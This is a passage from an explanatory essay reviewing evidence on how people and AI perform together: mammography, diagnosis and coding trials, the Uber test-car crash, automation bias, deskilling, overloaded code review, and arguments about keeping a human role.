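| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

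AI-supported screening thus detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore ruled out that increase fairly narrowly, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

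The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (calculated from the rates). Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel sees a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. There was also no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. This is encouraging, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

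The rule about the number of readers explains the lighter workload almost exactly. One reading for each of the 53,043 women, a second for the 3,800 high-risk examinations and the 368 that the software failed to score, and two for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings add up to 61,257 readings. The recorded number was 61,248. AI advice alone would not have reduced the workload. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which both readers had AI support. Detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, but the reading workload did not fall.

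It is harder to tell why detection rose, because the scores, marks and instructions all changed together in MASAI and nobody can say how much each contributed. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that two readers find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. MASAI removed the second reader from about 93% of examinations, yet detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, so the rest of the procedure more than made up for the loss. Part of the effect may come from showing radiologists the risk score, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them slower to recall a woman with a low score and more alert when the score was high. They note that two earlier studies, which used AI in other ways, found gains of only 4% to 5%, although those studies also used different software.

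The radiologists did more than approve the software's suggestions. The software rated 7.2% of examinations as high risk, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. Even in the extra-high-risk group, they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

That does not establish complementarity, because a developer who wanted the software to work alone would choose a stricter threshold. MASAI passes the augmentation test, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the complementarity test is met. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a study led by the Karolinska Institute in which AI alone and AI with one radiologist both matched two radiologists. Given such results, it is risky to assume that the remaining radiologist improves on the AI's accuracy. MASAI was also limited to one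 national programme that recalls few women, one manufacturer's X-ray equipment and one AI product.

### Radiologists who could see the AI's prediction

AI advice can fail to help even highly trained people. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists judged cases with and without AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but they did better when given extra information about the case that the AI did not have. The latest version (Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) reports the same results.

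Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgement, although both may depend on the same features of the image.

The second error is easiest to see with odds. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance to 50%. The AI then reports a finding of the same strength. If the AI used separate evidence, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, a chance of 90%, but if it reacted to the same shadow, the chance would still be 50%. A radiologist who always treats the AI's finding as separate evidence will therefore be too confident when it agrees with her. Because she also gives the AI too little weight, she may be too slow to change her mind when it disagrees.

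Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by AI, which is close to the deferral rule described earlier. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports a similar argument from the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar. Rajpurkar is also one of Agarwal's co-authors, so this is not independent support.

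Contrary to this advice, a radiologist in the MASAI trial read every examination and could see the AI's score, and the results were good. The trial shows that assisted reading can work when the procedure around it changes too. It does not refute Agarwal and colleagues, because nobody compared MASAI's procedure with one that assigned each examination to either a radiologist or the software alone.

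### Doctors who could consult a language model

Diagnosis from a written case is a more open-ended task. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 American physicians worked through up to six case descriptions in an hour. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, while the others had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

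Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points has a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

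The pair therefore clearly failed the complementarity test, and there was no firm evidence that it passed the augmentation test. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. The 92% overstates what GPT-4 could have done in a clinic, because somebody had already questioned and examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

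Later trials were more favourable. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 built for joint diagnosis and designed to address poor prompting. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, average accuracy was 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. Changing the procedure again seems to have mattered, although the cases and scoring differed from those of Goh and colleagues.

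*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested whether GPT-4 helps physicians decide what to do for a patient, such as which treatment to start. The trial randomised 92 physicians to work on five cases each, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were not significantly different from those of GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the physicians improved on the model.

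The only trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found was Goh and colleagues', and he concludes that AI assistance has been shown to help only with detection tasks. His criteria excluded preprints and his search was selective, so the conclusion is probably too strict. But he also gives a reason for caution, a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a model's ordinary suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them from bad advice.

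All the trials whose results are reported here used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer model would probably give better advice, but it would also perform better alone, making it harder for the person and model together to outperform it.

### Experienced programmers

In software, the best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

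Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Programmers who are surveyed about how much time AI saves them may therefore report a saving even when AI slowed them down.

The result applies to programmers who already knew their code thoroughly, so the AI could add relatively little. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking generated code they often rejected. A programmer new to a project might have gained from the same tools.

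METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed AI's largest benefits. METR decided to change the trial's design. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported speed.

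### Conditions for a better joint result

These studies most strongly support collaboration when the person contributes information the AI lacks, as in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, or greater skill, as with the bird pictures. If the AI is more accurate and the person has nothing to add, giving the person the final say on every case is likely to reduce accuracy.

The person also has to recognise bad advice without redoing the whole task. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, though it fits the time developers in METR's study spent checking code.

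People can get better at recognising bad advice if they find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers were correct. Experiments that did had somewhat better joint results. AI explanations were associated with complementarity when participants received this feedback, and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the differences.

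Dividing the work also seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, again without showing that the division caused them. MASAI is stronger evidence for redesigning a job, because it randomised women between two complete procedures. Sánchez cites a smaller example, a trial at four American stroke centres in which software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the whole team by group message. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner. The trial tested the software and the messaging together, and a more accurate reading of the scan would have saved little time if nobody had told the surgical team.

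With modest effort, an organisation can check whether its people and AI do better together than either alone by asking people to record a decision before they see the AI's answer and a final decision afterwards. Once the correct answers are known, it can compare how well the person, the AI and the pair did. The extra step takes time, so a hospital might do this for a random sample of cases and repeat it whenever the model changes.

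## Why human supervision often fails

When a machine does nearly all of a job, the remaining person usually supervises it. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and companies rely on it when they test driverless cars or let AI write their software. People often supervise badly, even though the work looks easy because most of it is watching a machine get things right. A psychologist described the reasons for this more than forty years ago.

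### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not automate and gains two new ones, monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
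3. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
4. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses practice and gradually forgets how it behaves.
5. The machine tends to fail in unusual conditions. The operator then has to take over a plant in trouble, at short notice, with less skill than before and little idea of what it has been doing.

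More reliable automation makes this worse because the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. If the computer uses more information than a person can follow, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

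Her paper is five pages long and is about industrial control, so it doesn't show how far each step applies to modern AI. Later evidence supports some steps better than others.

### Inattention: the Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h. The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency.

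According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she instead streamed a video on her phone for the whole trip and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

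The car's own system detected the woman before an attentive driver would have, but did very little about her:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changes the classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discards the object's earlier movements each time. |
| 1.2 | It calculates that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second pause in which it will not brake. It gives no alert. |
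| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |

The engineers had added the pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the pause, they relied on the operator. When the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the woman. Even then, the system did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision entirely. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar might have interfered with theirs. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

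The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the car. Contributing factors were the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the actions of the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem". Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company had good reason to expect bored operators. It could check on them with a camera inside the car but made poor use of it. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the camera recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

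Watching a video is a more deliberate lapse than the fading attention Bainbridge described, so the crash is weak evidence that a conscientious operator would also have failed. It is better evidence about the design, because the engineers relied on the operator to handle the emergencies their system handled worst, without any warning that one had begun.

### Automation bias

An attentive supervisor may still accept a wrong answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial mentioned earlier. Physicians who saw the model's ordinary suggestions scored about 85% on average, and those who saw serious errors in three of their six cases scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). If the errors lowered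 scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no group of physicians working without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. The model was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be in practice, where a long run of correct answers gives them less reason to check.

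Automation bias can also make supervisors miss problems that the system doesn't flag. A driller who trusts a kick adviser, for example, may ignore a rising mud tank level because no warning has appeared. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made the opposite mistake and gave AI predictions too little weight. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them perform worse, unless they can tell which answers to doubt.

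### Deskilling

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel at the end of 2021, then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

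The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to over-rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

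The study was observational, so something besides AI may have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. If busier doctors hurried, they could have missed more growths without losing any skill. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

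The study's detection rate with AI switched on adds to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, even though randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

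A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
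|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination, so there was no clear sign of lasting learning either. Some of these doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, which makes their result less certain.

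Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be temporary. That seems more plausible than doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience losing their skill within three months. If so, the Polish result reflects reduced attention more than lost skill, though it would still matter to a patient examined when the software was unavailable.

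Neither study tests Bainbridge's fourth step very well, because she was concerned with operators who rarely do the work themselves. Sánchez found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians apart from the Polish study. Doctors who train with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill, and no trial has yet followed them long enough to find out.

### Too much to review

AI can also produce more work than supervisors can check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

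The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Their total number had risen to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had risen only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Over the study period:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
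| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much careful reviewing as ever and approved much of the rest with little scrutiny.

That may have been a sensible use of their time. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and that code can become harder to maintain long before anyone reverses it. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending for the tools. The results show that there was less human review, but not how useful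 that review had been.

Public software projects give a more mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories, most of them from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people. Among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. Joint pull requests from developers with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny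 than those from core members.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can make the results worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct outputs. In 100,000 cases:

- The AI makes 100 errors, and the reviewer corrects 60 of them.
- The AI gets 99,900 cases right, and the reviewer overturns about 500 of them.

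Without review there would be 100 errors. With review there are about 540, because the reviewer misses 40 of the AI's errors and introduces 500 new ones. About 89% of the reviewer's 560 decisions to overrule the AI are mistakes.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct outputs. Review then reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 1 case in 121. If the AI were wrong in 1 case in 100, the reviewer would remove 600 errors and add 495 in every 100,000 cases. A company could therefore improve its AI until the same review process added more errors than it removed.

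The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If missing one of the AI's errors did more than about eight times the harm of wrongly overturning a correct output, reviewing everything would still be worthwhile, ignoring the reviewer's time. A missed cancer may well do that much more harm than an unnecessary second test. In code review, a mistaken objection may lead only to a short discussion. The formula also assumes that the reviewer performs just as well when errors become rarer. At 200 cases a day, this reviewer would meet an error about once a week, and Bainbridge's third step suggests that c would fall.

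### Green's case against oversight rules

If supervision works this poorly, a law that relies on it may cause harm as well as waste effort. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases.

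His second argument is political. Suppose a welfare office wants to use a flawed algorithm to decide who receives benefits. When critics object, the office promises that a caseworker will check every decision. The promise makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, although the caseworker lacks the time and information to find its mistakes. When the algorithm wrongly denies someone benefits, the caseworker who approved the decision takes the blame, while the officials who chose the algorithm and the company that sold it largely escape it.

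Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

The Uber investigation illustrates how attention can settle on the supervisor. The NTSB does not assign blame, but its statement of probable cause begins with the operator and treats the company's failures as contributing factors. Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping if applied beyond the policies he studied. In the MASAI trial, radiologists overruled the software on most of the mammograms it rated as high risk, and the whole procedure found more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial does not undermine his demand for evidence, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. Producing it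 for every minor algorithm would be slow and expensive, so a government would need some way to require more evidence where the stakes are higher.

### Is a nominal supervisor just bad design?

Advocates of human-centred AI can reply that none of this counts against their approach. A supervisor who cannot in practice notice a problem and act in time has responsibility without control. Shneiderman would treat that as a design failure, and the Uber car is a good example. Its designers could have warned the operator, kept Volvo's braking switched on and checked whether she was watching the road.

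The reply is persuasive about Uber but less persuasive as a general defence, because if every failure of supervision counts as bad design, no failure could ever show that supervision was the wrong approach. Designers can avoid this problem by setting a target in advance. For example, they might plant known errors among ordinary cases and require supervisors to catch 90% of them while overturning very few correct outputs. If repeated redesigns cannot meet the target, the task is probably unsuitable for supervision. In the example above, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have to overturn fewer than about 6 correct outputs in 10,000, and a better display might not be enough to achieve that.

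### Which remedies work?

Regular practice without AI, similar to what Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, may not be enough to prevent deskilling. In the later period of the Polish study, doctors performed nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, practising without it part of the time is not enough to keep people attentive. Practising without AI on patients may also deprive them of a benefit, since inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI than without it. Simulators avoid that problem, but they can include only the failures that somebody has thought of.

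Selective review is more promising when the AI can identify its doubtful cases. Suppose that in the earlier example it flags 1,000 of the 100,000 cases, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. A reviewer who sees only the flagged cases corrects 48 errors and introduces about 5, which leaves 57. This is better than full review or no review, and takes 1% of the work of full review. However, it depends entirely on the flags, and nobody reviews the other 20 errors. A random check of 1,000 unflagged cases would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them, so the organisation would also have to track the outcomes of the AI's decisions. For code, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, to set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

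Better alerts help only if they come early enough. If the Uber car had warned its operator as soon as it detected the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds, probably too little to look up, understand the danger and stop. An earlier warning would have relied on the system's inconsistent classifications and would probably have caused many false alarms. An alert triggered by the operator's behaviour would have avoided this problem, because a camera can detect that a driver has looked down for two seconds without detecting what is on the road. But such an alert only keeps the driver's eyes on the road, and a driver may look straight ahead without taking much in.

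The remaining option is to remove the supervisor and improve the machine instead. Uber did some of this after the crash, but kept its operators. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, gradually eliminated the one-second pause, and let its own system brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. None of these changes depends on anyone paying attention. Removing the supervisor can also make responsibility clearer, as when the manufacturer of LumineticsCore accepts liability for the results of its eye test. But removing the supervisor is safe only if the machine performs well enough alone, which Uber's car did not in 2018. If no combination of operators, alerts and automatic braking makes it safe enough to test such a machine on public roads, the company should keep it on a closed track.

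## Whether people should keep a role when the machine does better alone

Uber's test car still needed someone to watch the road in 2018, but where a machine performs better unsupervised, a task-focused engineer can argue that a person who adds cost and error harms the people the system serves. In the earlier reviewer example, human review raised errors from 100 to about 540 in 100,000 cases. If each case is a patient, the hospital pays for the review and gives about 440 more patients a wrong result, though none of them agreed to take that risk so that the reviewer could keep a job.

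The argument for letting the machine work alone is strong, but it assumes that the measure of success includes everything that matters and that the machine still does better in ordinary use. A machine that made fewer mistakes overall but missed more cancers might not be better. Where both assumptions hold, anyone who wants to keep a human role needs a reason other than the accuracy of each decision. The reasons usually given are skill, accountability, legitimacy, the worth of the work and human understanding. Performance data can settle only some of these claims.

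### Skill, accountability, legitimacy and the worth of work

The argument from skill is that people need practice in case the machine fails. This is a claim about performance, so data can be used to test whether the practice prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose a system is out of service for 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 cases a year, and is wrong in one of every 1,000 cases it handles. Staff in good practice get 2% of cases wrong, and staff out of practice get 10% wrong. Practice therefore prevents 80 errors during the outages. But if staff stay in practice by handling a tenth of the ordinary cases, they make about 190 more errors on those cases than the machine would. The practice then does more harm than good, unless staff can get it from old cases or a simulator. Longer outages could reverse the result. The true figures are uncertain because studies of deskilling have produced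 conflicting results.

Accountability is mostly a matter of values because it concerns who should answer when something goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that handing technical judgement to AI does not determine who should set its goals or answer for the consequences. But someone can answer for a system without deciding each case, as the manufacturer of LumineticsCore does by accepting liability for its results. Requiring a person to approve every result may weaken accountability, as when the caseworker takes the blame for a flawed algorithm. Zhu and colleagues cite Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

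Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Even if software predicted reoffending better than any judge, people would still have to decide how high a risk justifies keeping someone in prison, which depends on how their society weighs liberty against safety. A defendant may also reasonably want to put their case to a person who can respond to it. However, a judge who departs from an accurate prediction will sometimes be wrong, and someone else may suffer as a result. Legitimacy is a much weaker reason to keep a person reading mammograms, because the woman and the hospital already agree on what a correct reading is.

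The value of work to the people who do it is the hardest reason to weigh against performance. Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025), in *AI for Just Work*, reject the assumption that replacing people with AI frees them from toil. They see work as a way to live a meaningful and dignified life and to connect with other people, although they think only a privileged few can fully enjoy these benefits. A survey could measure how much radiologists value their work, but not how much extra risk a patient should accept for their sake, and it is hard to justify asking the patient to accept any. The radiologists' loss is a better reason to help them move into other work they value, with public money if necessary, than to keep them in the role. The argument for keeping a role is stronger when nobody else is worse off, as when people pay to hear a pianist although a machine could play the notes more accurately.

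### Understanding as a design goal

Human understanding is partly a matter of performance, since an engineer who understands a fault can repair it. Zhu and colleagues, who work at the Australian research agency CSIRO, argue that it remains valuable when the machine no longer needs anyone's help. An AI may produce a correct explanation that nobody understands, so better performance by the machine cannot supply this result. They give four rationales for making understanding a goal of what they call "understanding-first AI engineering":

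| Rationale | What understanding allows people to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency | Work out what they want | Someone explores different careers and changes their goal |
| Effective action | Reach an accepted goal, find faults and improve results | An engineer finds out why an AI-written program fails |
| Collective governance | See who decides, how they weigh trade-offs and who answers for the result | Residents learn who would bear the risks of a public investment |
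| Epistemic value | Understand something for its own sake | Someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity |

Only effective action is directly about performance. Under any of the four, a team would write a requirement that covers how deeply people should understand the subject, what help they may use, how to check their understanding and how much to spend on it. Zhu and colleagues propose five design patterns for meeting such requirements:

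- In a parallel learning workflow, people study the machine's work separately while the machine carries on.
- A separate explanatory model gives people a simpler account of a complex system, and engineers test where the two disagree.
- Branching and comparing goals lets people explore the effects of different priorities without changing the goal of the running system.
- Audience-specific views explain the same evidence to, say, engineers and residents, and keep the uncertainties and disagreements in both versions.
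- In a tested handover, a new team must show that it can find and combine the expertise it needs before it takes over.

The parallel workflow is the best answer here to the task-focused argument. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an AI repairs a computer service and the checked repair goes live at once, while an engineer reconstructs the fault and tries other repairs in a separate environment. The engineer learns without making the service worse for its users. This still takes the engineer's time, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a company under pressure could postpone the learning indefinitely.

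Their evaluation consists of two hypothetical cases. In the first, tests have already shown that an energy-storage material performs acceptably, but two explanations of how it degrades fit the data equally well. Scientists look for an experiment that would distinguish between them while the material stays in use. In the second, a community compares local energy plans. Residents who at first want as much power as possible explore a plan that protects more land, and an authorised body then makes the decision. The forecasts stay the same, so any change in the residents' priorities comes from understanding the trade-off.

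These cases show what a team might build, but nobody measured whether people understood more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged their own designs and that simpler arrangements might meet the same requirements. Many of the existing products they cite show only part of a pattern. Some customer-service software gives an employee a summary of the AI's conversation with a customer but does not check whether the employee understands it. The learning research they cite suggests that such details matter. In one study, students who had used AI without restrictions did worse at mathematics when they worked without it, while in another, a structured AI tutor improved learning.

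### What AI patents can show

A company may have good reasons to keep people involved but little incentive to do so. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, argue that automation dominates AI design and that human-centred ideas have had little influence on patents. They say they analysed 24,758 American AI patents by whether each emphasised automating tasks or involving people, but the two studies behind this claim used less direct methods.

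The larger study, *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023), compared the text of the patents with descriptions of 17,879 tasks from 759 occupations. A language model found the most similar patent for each task. A task counted as affected by AI if its similarity score was in the top tenth of all tasks, and an occupation's automation score was the share of its tasks that were affected. Cardiovascular technologists had the highest score, with 16 of 25 tasks affected, while radiologists had 7 of 17.

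Septiandri and colleagues measured augmentation by comparing the patents with detailed job titles from a census index, because new titles often reflect new kinds of expertise. A patent for forecasting solar power matched the title "solar thermal installer". It also matched the task of simulating a solar installation's energy output, so the same patent could add to both scores.

This method cannot show that automation dominates. It scores occupations instead of sorting patents into two groups, and its threshold counts about a tenth of all tasks as affected, whatever the patents contain. A match also shows only that a patent and a task concern similar things. A patent for software like that in the MASAI trial could match a radiologist's task of interpreting images and count as automation, although radiologists in that trial read every mammogram. Septiandri and colleagues expected AI to augment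 some of the affected occupations and noted that some of the affected industries were short of workers, a milder conclusion than Constantinides and Quercia later drew.

The other study, *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), covered 3,237 patents. A patent counted as disruptive if later inventors tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, and as consolidating if they tended to cite both. Consolidating patents mostly matched physical, predictable tasks that people do alone. Disruptive patents matched mental tasks more often than chance would explain. They also leaned towards tasks that people do alone, but that difference was not statistically significant. Neither kind was strongly linked to collaborative tasks.

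This last result does not show whether the patented tools would replace or help their users, although Constantinides and Quercia take it as a sign that inventors neglect augmentation. In their study, a collaborative task is one that people do with other people, but a tool can also augment a person who works alone, such as a radiologist reading a scan.

Patents are also an imperfect record of what companies do. A company may patent a system only to block a rival, or build one and keep the design secret. Industries differ in how much they patent, and the data end in 2022, before the spread of today's language models. Kim and colleagues did not test whether any of the matched tasks led to job losses.

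Constantinides and Quercia's explanations for a bias towards automation may still be right. They suggest that augmentation is harder to design, that inventors value efficiency and control, and that companies reward quick savings on labour. They also argue that human-computer interaction research seldom reaches industry. AI patents have cited 13.4% of publications from the field's main venues, compared with 25% of those from fields such as computer vision. Economists have developed the explanation about labour savings furthest.

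### Tools that make workers more useful

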